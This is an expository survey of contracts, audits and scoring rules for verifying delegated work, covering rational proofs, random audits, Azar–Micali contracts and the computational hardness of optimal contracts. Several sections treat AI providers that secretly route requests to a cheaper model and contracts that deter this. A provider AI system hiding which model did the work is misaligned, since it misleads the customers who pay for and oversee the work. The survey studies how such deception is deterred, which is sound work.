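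These results about teams still treat computing as free. *Outsourcing Computation* (Kong, Peikert and colleagues, 2019) includes its cost in a mechanism for two agents, each of which maximises its payment minus its computing costs. The principal needs time and memory only logarithmic in the number of steps and the amount of memory that the computation uses.

### Many tasks at once

Larger payments don't help if the agent has many tasks to choose from. Campanelli and Gennaro consider an agent that reports how many of n bits are 1 and is paid by Brier's rule. Counting honestly takes n steps and earns at most 2. Reporting a random number between 0 and n takes one step and earns 2 − (2n + 1)/(3n) on average, or about 1.33 when n is large, whatever the bits are. Two guesses therefore earn more on average than one honest answer, and the agent can make n guesses in the time an honest answer takes.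 Multiplying the payments raises both incomes in the same proportion.

Campanelli and Gennaro therefore propose a stricter standard. An agent that does no more work than one honest computation requires should not be able to earn more, across any number of tasks, than the honest agent earns from one. A scheme meets this standard if an agent that does a tenth of the work can never expect more than about a tenth of the payment. Brier's rule falls far short because it pays almost as much for a near miss as for the exact answer.

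One scheme pays the agent a fixed sum or nothing. The agent evaluates a circuit and reports the output together with the two values that enter the last gate. The principal checks that gate, picks one of the two values at random, and asks for the two values from which it was computed. She repeats this down to the input, which she checks directly. She pays only if every check succeeds. If a false output passes the check at the last gate, at least one of the two values entering that gate must also be false. The same holds at each gate below, so a circuit of depth d has at least one path that leads to a failed check. The principal follows such a path with probability at least 1/2ᵈ, or about one in a thousand for a depth of 10, and she can repeat the test to improve her chances.

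The proof that this scheme meets the stricter standard further assumes that there is no shortcut, meaning that an agent that does a tenth of the work gets the right answer only about a tenth of the time. It also assumes that the agent does its computing before the questions start, which the principal might enforce by demanding immediate replies. Under these assumptions, Campanelli and Gennaro prove that the scheme works for the circuits of the fast Fourier transform, a standard tool of signal processing. Whether a given problem has a shortcut is usually unknown, and a more capable agent is more likely to find one.

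### Rational proofs and interactive proofs compared

*Fiat-Shamir Goes Rational* (Campanelli and Datta, 2024) reports that producing a cryptographic proof usually takes a thousand or more times as much work as the computation itself, whereas a rational proof may add almost none. Campanelli, Ganesh and Gennaro (2023) presented what they describe as the first practical rational arguments for polynomial-time computations.

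The counting scheme also works in cases where sum-check fails. The principal needs the formula's value only at one genuine assignment, never at a point such as x = 10, so an oracle could replace the formula. For example, an expert could judge one randomly chosen case, and the principal could pay the agent for its count of all such cases. Azar and Micali use the same idea in their later contracts for data that are costly to collect.

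Most rational proofs for harder computations need several rounds of interaction, which is awkward for one of their most natural uses, automatic payment by a program on a blockchain. The usual way to remove interaction is the Fiat–Shamir transform, which takes the verifier's random choices from a hash, as Micali did with Kilian's protocol. Campanelli and Datta show that this transform makes two well-known schemes insecure, including the one by Campanelli and Gennaro. The principal reads only a few entries of the input, so an agent can reuse an honest transcript for another input that differs only in an entry she won't read, even if the correct answer is different. Adding a fingerprint of the whole input to the hash stops this attack, but Campanelli and Datta found others that still work.

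Compared with an interactive proof, a rational proof mainly loses the guarantee against an agent with other motives. In an interactive proof, a prover that badly wants a false claim accepted still fails almost every time. In a rational proof, the principal adopts whatever answer the agent gives, and the only obstacle to a lie is the money it costs the agent. In the 20-variable count, a bribe of slightly more than 2 × 10⁻¹² would be enough to change the answer by one. Moving the stated proportion by a percentage point would take a bribe of about 0.0002.

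An agent's attitude to risk also affects what it reports. A risk-averse agent that values a payment at its square root does best by stating about 17% when the true probability is 10%. The principal can correct for this by offering a fixed prize and using the Brier payment to set the probability of winning it, since any agent prefers a better chance at the same prize. Chen, McCauley and Singh use such a lottery to turn some rational proofs into interactive ones, treating a win for the agent as acceptance by the verifier. The conversion works if the best possible payment is noticeably higher for every true statement than for any false one.

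The counting scheme doesn't satisfy that condition, because its payments depend on the count as well as on the agent's honesty. If one assignment in eight satisfies a formula and the agent falsely answers that none does, it earns 1.75 on average, more than the 1.5 that an honest agent earns when the count is four in eight. A high payment therefore doesn't show that the answer is true. The principal also can't tell from a payment whether the agent could do the work, since an agent that cannot finish the count earns most by stating its best estimate in the same form as an exact answer.

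## Audits and contracts when looking at the evidence is costly

In the counting scheme, the principal's one test takes her almost no effort. If she has to repeat an experiment or pay an expert to read a file, each look at the evidence is expensive, so she will want to look as rarely as she can.

### Random audits

The simplest approach is to check a few answers at random and pay well for the ones that are right. Suppose honest work costs the agent c, and an agent that does no work can guess the right answer with probability p. The principal checks each answer with probability ε. She pays a bonus B if she checks the answer and finds it correct, and nothing otherwise. On average an honest agent earns εB − c and a guessing agent earns εpB, so honest work pays at least as well as guessing if

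B ≥ c/(ε(1 − p)).

If the work costs $100, the principal checks 1% of answers, and half of all guesses are right, the bonus must be at least $20,000. She pays it for one job in a hundred, or $200 per job on average. Half of that covers the agent's work, and the other half matches what the agent could have earned by guessing. If a full check costs $10,000, checking adds an average of $100 per job. She spends $300 per job in total, compared with $10,000 per job just to check every answer.

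The average payment is c/(1 − p) however often the principal checks, so she pays more when answers are easier to guess. If 99% of companies obey a certain law, an agent that always answers "no, it didn't break the law" is right 99% of the time, so p = 0.99. The bonus then rises to $1 million and the average payment to $10,000, and the principal might as well have an expert read every file. She can bring the average back to about $200 by paying more for the rarer answer, with $1 million for a correct "yes" and about $10,100 for a correct "no". To do this, she must know how rare violations are and be able to pay the $1 million.

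Fines are an alternative if the agent can afford them. Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues (2008), in *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation*, studied projects such as SETI@home, which used volunteers' computers to search radio signals for signs of alien life. Some volunteers modified the software to climb the project's leaderboard, and one version did no computation and returned made-up results. Belenkiy and colleagues propose paying contractors a reward unless the principal catches them in an error, in which case they pay a fine. If she audits 1% of jobs and a guesser is right half the time, she catches the guesser once in 200 jobs on average. With a $100 reward, the fine must be at least $19,900 to make guessing unprofitable. The principal no longer overpays, but she can hire only contractors who can put down a $19,900 deposit for a $100 job.

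They also propose making guessing harder by requiring the contractor to return a hash of all its intermediate results along with the answer. A contractor who guesses "no" cannot also guess the hash, so p falls almost to zero. This works only if the principal has specified the program and there is no shortcut to the intermediate results. An agent that reads legal records in its own way has no fixed sequence of steps for an expert to reproduce.

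Good work can also fail a check. If it passes with probability s and cheap work passes with probability p, the bonus formula has s − p in place of 1 − p, and c is the difference in cost between the two. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) considers AI companies that can secretly send a customer's requests to a cheaper model. On one set of benchmark tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50%, while Opus cost 3.36 times as much to run. Even if the customer checks every task, she has to pay, on average, about 3.9 times the cost of running Opus to make it worth the company's while to use it.

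Paying per success also fails if the customer leaves as soon as one task succeeds. The provider then gets a single payment whichever model it uses, and Sonnet reaches a first success at about 36% of the good model's cost. Velasevic and colleagues show that, among contracts that work for every stopping rule, the one with the smallest maximum payment is a statistical test. It pays according to how much more likely the whole record of results is under the good model than under the cheap one.

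### Costly state verification

Economists have studied costly audits since Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), which examines why firms promise investors a fixed repayment instead of a share of their earnings. In the model, only the firm knows how its project turned out unless an investor pays for an audit. If audits can't be random, the best contract is debt. The firm repays a fixed sum, and the investor audits only if the firm says it can't pay, because that is the only lie that would save it money. Insurance with a deductible works the same way, since the insurer doesn't investigate losses too small to claim.

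Townsend also found that random audits can do better, because the threat of an audit deters lying even if audits are rare. If the punishment can be severe enough, the audits can be as rare as the principal likes. Similarly, a large enough bonus lets her check as rarely as she likes. In the $100 example, she could check one answer in a million and offer a bonus of $200 million. Her average payment would still be $200, and she would spend almost nothing on checking. However rarely she checks, a contract with fewer checks and a larger bonus would be cheaper, so there is no best contract.

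Saig, Garbuz and colleagues proved in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) that there may also be no best contract when a customer buys text from an AI company and can pay for a closer inspection of its quality. A best contract does exist if an inspection can only reduce the payment, or if the customer can't commit to inspecting at a given rate. Such a commitment is hard to enforce because, once the company has done the work, the customer saves money by not inspecting it.

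A limit on the bonus forces the principal to check more often. In the $100 example, if she can pay at most $2,000, she has to check 10% of the answers. *Optimal Contracts for Outsourced Computation* (Pham, Khouzani and Cid, 2014) works out the cheapest contracts when fines, audits and the principal's budget are all limited. If she has to inspect every time, inspection can use up the whole gain. In an example from Saig and colleagues, the work is worth 2 to the principal and costs the agent 1. She can find out whether the agent did it only by inspecting, which costs another 1, so she has nothing left after paying for both.

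A principal with many agents also has to decide which claims to audit. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) uses the example of a US benefit for people with less than $2,000 in countable assets. In one of its numerical cases, a low claim pays 1, a high claim pays 2, and an applicant caught making a false high claim loses 4. If the agency audits a quarter of the high claims, a false one earns 2 − 4/4 = 1 on average, the same as an honest low claim. Auditing slightly more than a quarter therefore keeps everyone honest, and the agency never needs to audit low claims.

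### When one full check is too expensive

Even if audits are rare, the principal must be able to carry one out. Azar and Micali give the example of 100 scientific experiments, each of which would take the agent a day and the principal a year. Checking them all would take her a century, so the agent would refuse the job, knowing that she would die before she could pay. In another example, an information company sells a statistic calculated from its private database. The customer can't afford to rebuild the database, and the company can't show it to her without giving away the data its business depends on.

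Azar and Micali's 2018 paper shows that the principal often needs to look at only one input. In the model, she wants the value of a function f of n inputs, each a number between 0 and 1. Learning any k of the inputs costs the agent c(k) and the principal γ(k), and each extra input costs the agent no more than it costs her. Neither knows the inputs at first, but both know the probability distribution they come from. Once someone has the inputs, calculating f is free. Azar and Micali call a contract direct if the agent reports a single number, the principal then looks at some randomly chosen inputs, and what she pays the agent depends only on the report and what she saw.

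The principal can elicit a sum with a direct contract and a single look at the evidence. Suppose she wants the total of the 100 experimental results, and the agent reports z. She repeats one experiment chosen at random and gets a result x. She then tosses a biased coin that lands heads with probability x, and pays the agent as in the counting scheme, with z/100 as the forecast probability of heads. The overall chance of heads is the average of the 100 results, so the agent maximizes its expected pay by reporting the true total.

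The principal spends one year on this instead of a hundred. When she repeats the experiment, her result needn't match the agent's exactly, because random errors that average out don't change the overall chance of heads. The contract also works for any sum of bounded terms that each depend on one input, since she can shift and rescale the terms to lie between 0 and 1.

### Why a product is harder

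For a product, no direct contract works unless the principal looks at every input. Azar and Micali prove this with inputs that can be 1 or −1, and two inputs are enough to show why. Suppose the agent reports whether the product is 1 or −1, and the principal reads only one input. On average, the agent then earns a(x₁) + b(x₂) more by reporting "1" than by reporting "−1", where a(x₁) comes from the cases in which she reads x₁ and b(x₂) from the cases in which she reads x₂.

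The product is 1 when the inputs are equal, so a(1) + b(1) and a(−1) + b(−1) must both be positive. It is −1 when they differ, so a(1) + b(−1) and a(−1) + b(1) must both be negative. But the first two expressions add up to the same total as the last two, which can't be both positive and negative.

A principal who reads 99 of 100 inputs still cannot determine their product, because changing the sign of the unread input would reverse the product's sign without changing anything she read.

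The argument depends on the agent reporting only a number. If it sent all 100 inputs, the principal could check one at random and do the multiplication herself. Azar and Micali are mainly interested in data sets too large to send, and mention the 30 petabytes a year that the Large Hadron Collider produces.

### Any continuous function in two rounds

The principal can still buy a product if she asks the agent a follow-up question, because a product can be rewritten using sums:

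xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4.

The right-hand side is a sum of two terms, and each term depends on a quantity, x + y or x − y, that is itself a sum. A theorem of Kolmogorov's extends this to every continuous function of n inputs. Any such function can be written as

f = Φ₀(w₀) + Φ₁(w₁) + … + Φ₂ₙ(w₂ₙ),

where each Φ is a continuous function of one variable and each w is a sum of n terms that depend on one input each.

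The agent first reports a value for f. The principal picks one of the inner sums at random, say w₃, and asks for its value, and the agent reports v. The principal then looks up one input at random and makes two payments, each by the method for sums. The payment for v uses the input she looked up, and the payment for f uses Φ₃(v) as if she had looked it up too.

As with the earlier nested counts, the agent might lie about v to earn more on its other report, so the principal multiplies the payment for v by a large constant. No constant can rule out every lie, because under Brier's rule the loss from a small error is proportional to its square, while the gain on the other payment can be proportional to the error itself. But a large enough constant keeps the lies so small that the reported value of f is within any margin of error she chooses. She can therefore get an approximate answer to any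 continuous problem by looking at one input.

Azar and Micali also prove that one round isn't enough if the payment is a concave function of the report, meaning that its graph never bends upwards. They again use the product of inputs that can be 1 or −1, with a margin of error below 1. For each possible set of inputs, a curve shows the agent's average payment for every possible report. It must peak near 1 if the product is 1 and near −1 if the product is −1. Because the curves are concave, adding all those for product 1 gives a total that peaks near 1, and adding all those for product −1 gives a total that peaks near −1. But if the principal always leaves one input unread, flipping that input pairs each case in one group with a case in the other that looks the same to her. The two totals are then the same curve, which can't peak in both places. The proof doesn't rule out one-round contracts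 with payments that aren't concave.

### How large the payments must be

Even for a sum, the payments must be large enough to make the agent learn the last input. Suppose the results of the 100 experiments are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent that skips an experiment and assumes a result of 0.5 loses, on average, 1/60,000 of a unit of payment under Brier's rule. A unit must therefore be worth at least 60,000 days of the agent's work to make the experiment worthwhile.

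An agent that does no experiments and reports a total of 50 receives 1.5 units, or 90,000 days' pay, whether the coin lands heads or tails. At the minimum payment level, an honest agent receives 90,100 days' pay on average and spends 100 of them on the work, so the principal pays about 900 times what the work costs. If the agent could send her all 100 results, she could repeat one experiment and pay slightly more than 100 days' wages if the result matched. Each experiment the agent skipped or invented would then reduce its expected pay by a little more than the day it saved.

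Azar and Micali point out that if the agent has unlimited liability, the principal can recover the excess by charging a fee in advance, here 90,000 days' pay. But the fee makes honest work risky. If the true average is 0.53, an honest agent ends up either 3,392 days' pay ahead or 3,808 behind, after the fee and the cost of the work. An agent that does nothing and reports 50 always breaks even. At the minimum payment level, a risk-neutral agent is indifferent between the two, and a risk-averse one will do nothing.

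*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) shows how to correct the payments for one standard type of risk aversion if the principal knows how strong it is. If she doesn't know, she can learn little from the agent because, apart from some special cases, a rule for a yes-or-no event that works at every strength of this risk aversion can reward the agent only for naming the more likely outcome. The lottery for a fixed prize described earlier avoids this problem.

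Brier's rule is also an inefficient way to reward effort. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, found that Brier's rule can be arbitrarily worse than the best rule when the maximum payment is fixed. Suppose the agent has to do all 100 experiments or none. Under the best rule, the agent reports only whether the total is above or below 50. The principal then repeats one experiment, gets result x, and pays in proportion to x if the agent said "above" and to 1 − x if it said "below". This requires a maximum payment of about 4,300 days' pay, compared with 120,000 under Brier's rule. A small additional Brier payment would also get the agent to report the total.

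### What the principal must already know

The principal calculates these payments from the probability distribution of the inputs, which Azar and Micali assume both parties know. Suppose she sets the unit at 60,000 days' pay, but the agent knows the results always fall between 0.4 and 0.6. Skipping an experiment then costs the agent only a twenty-fifth of a day's pay on average, so it skips the work and reports 50. An agent that is more capable than the principal may well know better than she does which results to expect.

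She must also be able to look up any of the inputs. If the agent knows that she cannot check 40 of the experiments, she cannot reward it for doing them. If the inputs are passages of text that only an expert can judge, each lookup is only as reliable as the expert.

The assumption that calculation is free matters most for the two-round contract, in which both parties have to evaluate Kolmogorov's functions. With 100 inputs and inner terms between −1 and 1, the proof multiplies the payment for v by at least 12 million divided by the total squared error it allows in the inner sums. Kolmogorov's theorem guarantees only that the outer functions are continuous, so they may change very quickly, and the allowed error may have to be tiny. The result therefore shows that one look can be enough in principle, but it doesn't provide an affordable contract.

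If the data take no effort to obtain but the calculation takes a lot of computation, the contracts don't help, because they reward the agent only for gathering inputs. Azar and Micali expect that case to require methods like the succinct arguments of Kilian and Micali, although they think much simpler protocols would work if the agent were motivated only by money.

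## How hard it is to compute the best contract

The principal can work out the payments in an audit or a scoring rule with a few lines of algebra. But finding the best possible contract may require a computation that nobody knows how to do quickly, even when she sees all the outcomes and knows exactly how the agent's choices affect them.

### One linear program per action

With a short list of outcomes there is no difficulty. In an example from the 2026 survey by Dütting and colleagues, the outcome is worth 0, 1 or 7 to the principal. An idle agent always produces 0. Moderate effort costs the agent 1 and produces 1 or 7 with equal probability. High effort costs 2 and produces 7 five times out of six and 1 otherwise. To buy high effort as cheaply as possible, the principal looks for payments t₀, t₁ and t₇, none of them negative, that minimise the expected payment t₁/6 + 5t₇/6 under two constraints:

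t₁/6 + 5t₇/6 − 2 ≥ t₁/2 + t₇/2 − 1

t₁/6 + 5t₇/6 − 2 ≥ t₀.

The first constraint makes high effort at least as attractive to the agent as moderate effort, and the second makes it at least as attractive as idling. The solution pays 3 for the outcome worth 7 and nothing for the others. On average, high effort brings the principal 6 and she pays 2.5, so she keeps 3.5. A second linear program shows that moderate effort would leave her with 3, and an idle agent brings her nothing, so she pays for high effort.

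Each linear program has one unknown payment per outcome, so it becomes very large when an outcome has many parts. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2020), in *The Complexity of Contracts*, consider a company that hires an agent to sell its products. The outcome is the set of products that the agent sells. With 30 products there are 2³⁰ possible sets, so each linear program has 1,073,741,824 unknown payments. But if the products sell independently of one another, the company can describe the whole job with a cost and 30 probabilities for each action, plus its profit on each product.

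### Three actions are enough to make it hard

If the agent has n actions, there is always a best contract that pays for at most n − 1 outcomes. With three actions and a billion possible outcomes, the principal needs to name at most two outcomes and the payment for each, but she has to find the right ones among the billion.

The best contract is easy to compute when the agent has only two actions, effort and idling. The principal pays for a single outcome, the one whose probability under effort is highest relative to its probability under idling. Because the products sell independently, she can find this outcome by considering them one at a time and including each product that effort makes more likely to sell.

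That method fails when there are two ways to avoid the work. Suppose honest work sells each of two products with probability 1/2, one shortcut always sells both, and another never sells either. An agent that tosses a coin to choose a shortcut also sells each product half the time, so looking at either product alone can't show whether the agent worked honestly. But only honest work can lead to exactly one sale, so paying for exactly one sale deters both shortcuts. With 30 products and less extreme shortcuts, the most revealing combination could be any of the billion combinations. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen prove that finding the best contract is NP-hard for any fixed number of actions greater than two.

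The problem becomes tractable again if the agent is willing to accept a small loss to act as the principal intends. Suppose rewards are scaled so that no action brings more than 1 on average, and call a contract δ-incentive-compatible if the agent loses at most δ by acting as intended. For any fixed number of actions, the three researchers give an algorithm that finds such a contract in time polynomial in the number of products and 1/δ, and the contract earns the principal at least as much as the best exactly incentive-compatible one.

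If the agent isn't willing to give up even δ, the principal can repair the contract by multiplying all the payments by 1 − √δ and adding a share √δ of the reward. With δ = 0.0001, she pays 99% of the original amounts plus 1% of the reward, and keeps at least 99% of her original profit minus 0.0099. So when the agent has only a few actions, she loses very little profit to NP-hardness unless her profit was tiny to begin with.

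### Many actions and the reduction from MAX-3SAT

When the agent has many possible actions, it is NP-hard to find a contract that earns the principal at least 1/c of what the best contract would earn, for any constant c, however large. The proof starts from MAX-3SAT, the problem of satisfying as many conditions of a 3SAT formula as possible. A random assignment satisfies 7/8 of the conditions on average, because each condition excludes only one of the eight settings of its three variables. Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas that can be fully satisfied from formulas in which no assignment satisfies much more than 7/8 of the conditions.

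Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen turn such a formula into a contract problem. They start with a job in which incentives are expensive. In one version, success is worth 100 to the principal. Effort costs the agent 98.01 and always succeeds, while idling costs nothing and succeeds 1% of the time. Effort creates a surplus (reward minus cost) of 1.99. But if the principal can pay only for success, she has to pay 99 to induce effort, which leaves her with 1, about half of that surplus. She would get the same amount on average by paying nothing and letting the agent idle.

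The next step adds one worthless on/off signal for each variable of the formula and replaces idling with one shortcut for each condition. When the agent makes an effort, every signal behaves like a fair coin. A shortcut sets the three signals in its condition to values that violate it and leaves the rest to chance. For the condition "x or y or not z", the shortcut turns x and y off and z on.

Each pattern of signals now corresponds to an assignment, with "on" meaning true, and a shortcut can produce a pattern only if that pattern violates the shortcut's condition. If some assignment satisfies the whole formula, no shortcut can produce its pattern. The principal can then choose to pay only when she sees both success and that pattern. An agent that takes a shortcut earns nothing under this contract, so she needs to pay only 98.01 on average for effort and keeps the whole surplus of 1.99.

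Now suppose that every assignment violates almost an eighth of the conditions. Then almost an eighth of the shortcuts can produce any given pattern, and each does so eight times as often as effort does, because it leaves three fewer signals to chance. An agent that picks a shortcut at random therefore produces every pattern almost as often as one that makes an effort. The signals are nearly useless, and the principal again gets about half of the surplus. An algorithm that always found a contract worth more than 65% of the best one could tell the two kinds of formula apart. The same holds if the agent is willing to give up as much as 1/400. To rule out larger constants, the researchers use jobs with more levels of effort, in which the principal gets only about a third or a quarter of the surplus, and so on.

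### Paying a share of the reward

A linear contract pays the agent a fixed share of the reward, like a sales commission. The principal can easily find the best share, because she only has to check the shares at which the agent would switch from one action to another. In the example with rewards of 0, 1 and 7, a share of 1/4 is enough to motivate moderate effort, and a share of 1/2 is enough to motivate high effort. Either share leaves her with 3, compared with 3.5 under the best contract.

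The loss from using a linear contract can be much larger. Dütting and colleagues' survey reports that, with n actions, the best contract can earn almost n times as much as the best linear one, but never more than n times. Large losses require a wide range of both rewards and costs, because the ratio between the two earnings grows at most with the logarithm of either range. In one example with five actions, where the highest expected reward is 100 million times the lowest, every linear contract earns the principal at most 1, while the best contract can earn almost 5.

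Linear contracts have a better guarantee if the agent will give up δ. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen prove that some linear contract then earns at least a fraction

(1 − γ) / (⌈log₁₊δ(1/γ)⌉ + 1)

of the largest possible surplus, for any γ between 0 and 1, however many actions there are. The guarantee is weak in numbers. With δ = 0.1, the best choice of γ gives about 6%. In support of the relaxation, they cite evidence that employees often do more than their pay requires. An AI system trained to maximise its payment may not be so generous.

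### When the principal can only sample

All these results assume that the principal knows the probability of each outcome under each action. If she doesn't, she might have to try each action many times and count the results. In the worst case, this sampling fails even with two actions and two products, although that case is easy to solve when she knows the probabilities.

The proof compares two jobs that differ only in which of the two products is the better sign of effort. When the agent makes an effort, both products sell very rarely, so the principal can't tell which job she has until a trial with effort leads to a sale. Before that, her best option is a contract that suits both jobs, which earns at most 87% of what the right contract would earn. The number of trials she needs to do better grows as 1/√η, where η is the probability of the rarest outcome. If η is 10⁻¹², she needs more than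 300,000 trials for 95% confidence. A rare outcome hardly affects the average reward, but it can be the best evidence of what the agent did, and the best contract depends heavily on it.

Sampling works if no outcome is too rare. With ten actions and outcomes that each have a probability of at least 1%, about 32 million trials of each action are enough to get within 0.05 of the best profit with 95% confidence, provided the agent is willing to give up 0.04 of its own payoff. But 30 yes-or-no signals have about a billion possible outcomes, at least one of which must have a probability of one in a billion or less, so the result is of no practical help in that case.

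### Agents that combine actions

The hardness can also come from the agent's side. In the model that Feldman (2025) surveys in *Combinatorial Contract Design*, a project either succeeds or fails, and the agent can carry out any subset of n actions. There are only two outcomes, so the best contract is always linear, and the principal has to choose just one number, the share α that the agent gets if the project succeeds. The agent then picks the set S that maximises

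αf(S) − c(S),

where f(S) is the chance of success and c(S) the cost. As α rises, the agent moves to sets that cost more and succeed more often. The principal only needs to consider the values of α at which it switches, because between two switches a higher share costs her more and changes nothing.

In one of Feldman's examples, three actions add 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 to the chance of success and cost the agent 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. If success is worth 1, the agent adds the first action when offered 1/3 of that value, the second at 1/2 and the third at 4/5. The principal keeps an average of 0.2, 0.25 and 0.2 at these three shares, so she offers 1/2.

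When contributions add up like this, the agent switches at most n times. Contributions can also overlap, as when two software tests catch many of the same bugs. A function is submodular if each action adds less when the agent has already done others. For some submodular functions, the agent switches 2ⁿ − 1 times, going through every possible set of actions. The problem is still tractable for some types of overlap, including a class called gross substitutes, where the number of switches grows at most as n². It is also tractable when actions reinforce one another, because a higher share then only adds actions to the agent's set.

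Finding the best share is NP-hard for submodular functions in general. In the instances that prove this, only two shares could be best. The hard part is working out what the agent would do under each, which the principal has to know to compare them.

Even if the agent can solve its own problem and the principal can ask what it would do at any given share, she needs exponentially many questions in the worst case to find the exact best share. The proof constructs a project in which exponentially many shares give the same profit and one hidden among them gives more. Each answer reveals information about only a few of the possible sets. This bound doesn't depend on whether P equals NP.

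Being able to ask how the agent would respond to a contract makes a great difference if the principal accepts an approximation. Ezra, Feldman and Schlesinger showed that if she can only look up the chance of success for sets of actions she chooses, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves any constant factor for submodular functions unless P equals NP. For the wider XOS class, where the chance of success is the best of several additive scores, no such algorithm can guarantee a factor much better than √n, where n is the number of actions. With 10,000 actions, she might earn a hundredth of the best profit. If she can also ask how the agent would respond, she can get as close to the best profit as she likes with a number of questions polynomial in n. The hard part of finding an approximate answer is therefore predicting the agent's response rather than choosing the share.

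*Approximating Combinatorial Contracts with Arbitrary Costs* (Deng, Li and Liu, 2026) explains why an approximation needs so few questions. Let δ* be the share that the principal keeps under the best contract. If she keeps slightly less, say 0.95δ*, the agent gets more, so it chooses a set of actions that succeeds at least as often. She therefore earns at least 95% of the best profit, so she only has to find δ* roughly. She first learns the largest possible surplus by asking what the agent would do if it received the whole reward. She then guesses which action contributes most on its own, and uses the guess and the surplus to narrow δ* to a range whose ends differ by a factor of at most n². She tries shares across that range, each 10% smaller than the last, and repeats this for each of the n possible guesses.

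With 60 actions, the method takes fewer than 5,000 questions and guarantees 90% of the best profit. It works for any costs, as long as two sets of actions together never achieve more than the sum of what they achieve separately. It also tolerates small mistakes by the agent. If the agent's choices fall short of its best by up to 0.001, the principal's guarantee drops by a further 0.03.

The best contract is harder to compute for a team. Feldman gives an example with two workers, where effort costs each of them a quarter of the reward. One working alone succeeds half the time, and both together succeed three-quarters of the time. The principal can hire one worker for half of the reward and keep, on average, a quarter of it. To make both work, she would have to promise each of them the entire reward, because each adds only 0.25 to the chance of success when the other is already working. Finding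 the best team is NP-hard even if the workers' contributions add up, though she can then approximate it closely. For submodular functions, which have diminishing returns, there are algorithms that guarantee a constant fraction of the best profit, but the fraction may be small. The main argument in Feldman's survey gives 1/128.

A budget can remove even that guarantee. *One Action Too Many* (Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues, 2025) studies teams whose members together can receive at most a fixed part of the reward. With submodular functions, no algorithm that makes polynomially many queries can guarantee any finite approximation factor, even if only one member can choose between two ways of working and everyone else can only work or not. In the paper's construction, the one valuable action is affordable only if a particular half of the other members also work. With 60 other members there are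 about 10¹⁷ halves to choose from, and any wrong choice leaves the principal with almost nothing. A constant factor is possible again if she drops the budget, if every member can only work or not, or if the function has the gross-substitutes property.

### Contracts that also choose what to inspect

A customer who buys text from an AI company may also have to decide whether to pay for a closer look at each answer. In 2024 Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen proposed paying for AI-written text according to an automatic quality score, to discourage the company from substituting a cheaper model. In 2026 Saig and colleagues extended this approach to what they call adaptive contracts. The company secretly chooses a model. The customer first sees a cheap signal, such as the length of the answer, and may then pay for a better inspection, such as a human judgement. The contract specifies which signals lead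 to an inspection, what she pays the company if there is no inspection, and what she pays it for each possible inspection result.

Once the customer has decided which signals to inspect, a linear program gives the best payments. But with 30 possible signals there are again 2³⁰ ways to decide. Saig and colleagues show that she doesn't need to try them all if the company has few models, because at least one best contract has her inspect no more signals than there are models. With three models and 30 signals, she has only 4,526 inspection policies to try. The problem is also tractable when the signal and the later evaluation are independent, as they are when each comes from a separate random batch of tests. The best contract that induces the company to use its most expensive model then pays for only one combination of signal and result.

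Without such restrictions, it is NP-hard to find a contract that earns the customer any constant fraction of the best profit. The proof uses the independent set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a network, no two of which are linked. Each point becomes a signal, and the customer sees one at random whatever the company does, so the customer learns nothing about the company's behavior from the signal alone. For each link, the company has one way to cheat, which the customer can detect only by inspecting a signal at either end of the link.

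Honest work costs so little in this construction that a small payment induces it, provided every way of cheating carries some risk of detection. The customer's main expense is inspection, so she wants to inspect as few signals as possible while covering at least one end of every link. No two of the signals she leaves uninspected are linked, so they form an independent set, and her profit is roughly proportional to its size. If five signals form a ring, for example, she has to inspect three and can ignore two. A good approximation to the best contract would therefore give a good approximation to the largest independent set, which is NP-hard to find.

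If the customer can commit to random inspections, this difficulty disappears. As with random audits, larger payments let her inspect as rarely as she likes, and solving a few linear programs gives the profit she approaches. If she can't commit to an inspection rate, the problem is again NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor.

Saig and colleagues first tested their contracts on real answers to 805 prompts from the AlpacaEval benchmark. The company could use GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4o. The customer could see for free whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and could pay a person to compare it with an answer from GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers assumed that an answer that won the comparison was worth $2 to her. Under the best contract, she paid $0.03 for a long answer without inspecting it, and she inspected every short answer and paid $0.47 if it won. This made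 GPT-4o the company's best choice and left the customer with an average of $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best contract that didn't adapt. Finding the best contract was easy because two signals allow only four inspection policies.

The second experiment used 500 software bugs from the SWE-bench benchmark and six OpenAI models, the best of which was GPT-5. The customer ran two tests and could then pay for eight more. Under the best contract, when tests were cheap, the customer ran the extra tests if the first two succeeded. At a higher price, the customer ran them only if both failed, and at a still higher price, never. When the researchers varied the number of tests in each stage, the cheapest combination was three tests followed by 17. Both experiments are far from the theory's hard cases because they involve few signals and few models.

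Ezra, Leonardi and Russo consider a different kind of inspection, in which the principal can pay to find out whether the agent's action belongs to a particular set, and the price depends on the set. For example, a customer of an AI company might pay to check whether one of two approved models wrote an answer. She doesn't have to judge the answer herself, which helps if she is less capable than the agent. But she learns only about what the agent did, and an approved model may still have given a wrong answer.

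### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, computer scientists often treated NP-hardness as a sign that a problem takes exponential time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3SAT takes exponential time, supported this reading. If the hypothesis held and a 3SAT formula could be translated into a contract problem of about the same size, the contract problem would take exponential time too. The translation from MAX-3SAT above keeps the size about the same, turning a formula with m variables and k conditions into a job with m + 1 signals and k + 1 actions.

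The refutation by OpenAI's model removed that support. Anthropic posted a second refutation the next day, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Its algorithm, which an internal Claude model discovered, also counts the satisfying assignments, and a computer has checked the proof. As Szeider notes, every lower bound that assumed the hypothesis, or its stronger version SETH, now rests on a false premise. We can therefore no longer safely infer from NP-hardness that finding the best contract takes exponential time.

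The NP-hardness results and the lower bounds on the number of questions still hold. The lower bounds measure how much the principal has to learn about the agent, and she couldn't learn any of that from a faster algorithm for 3SAT.

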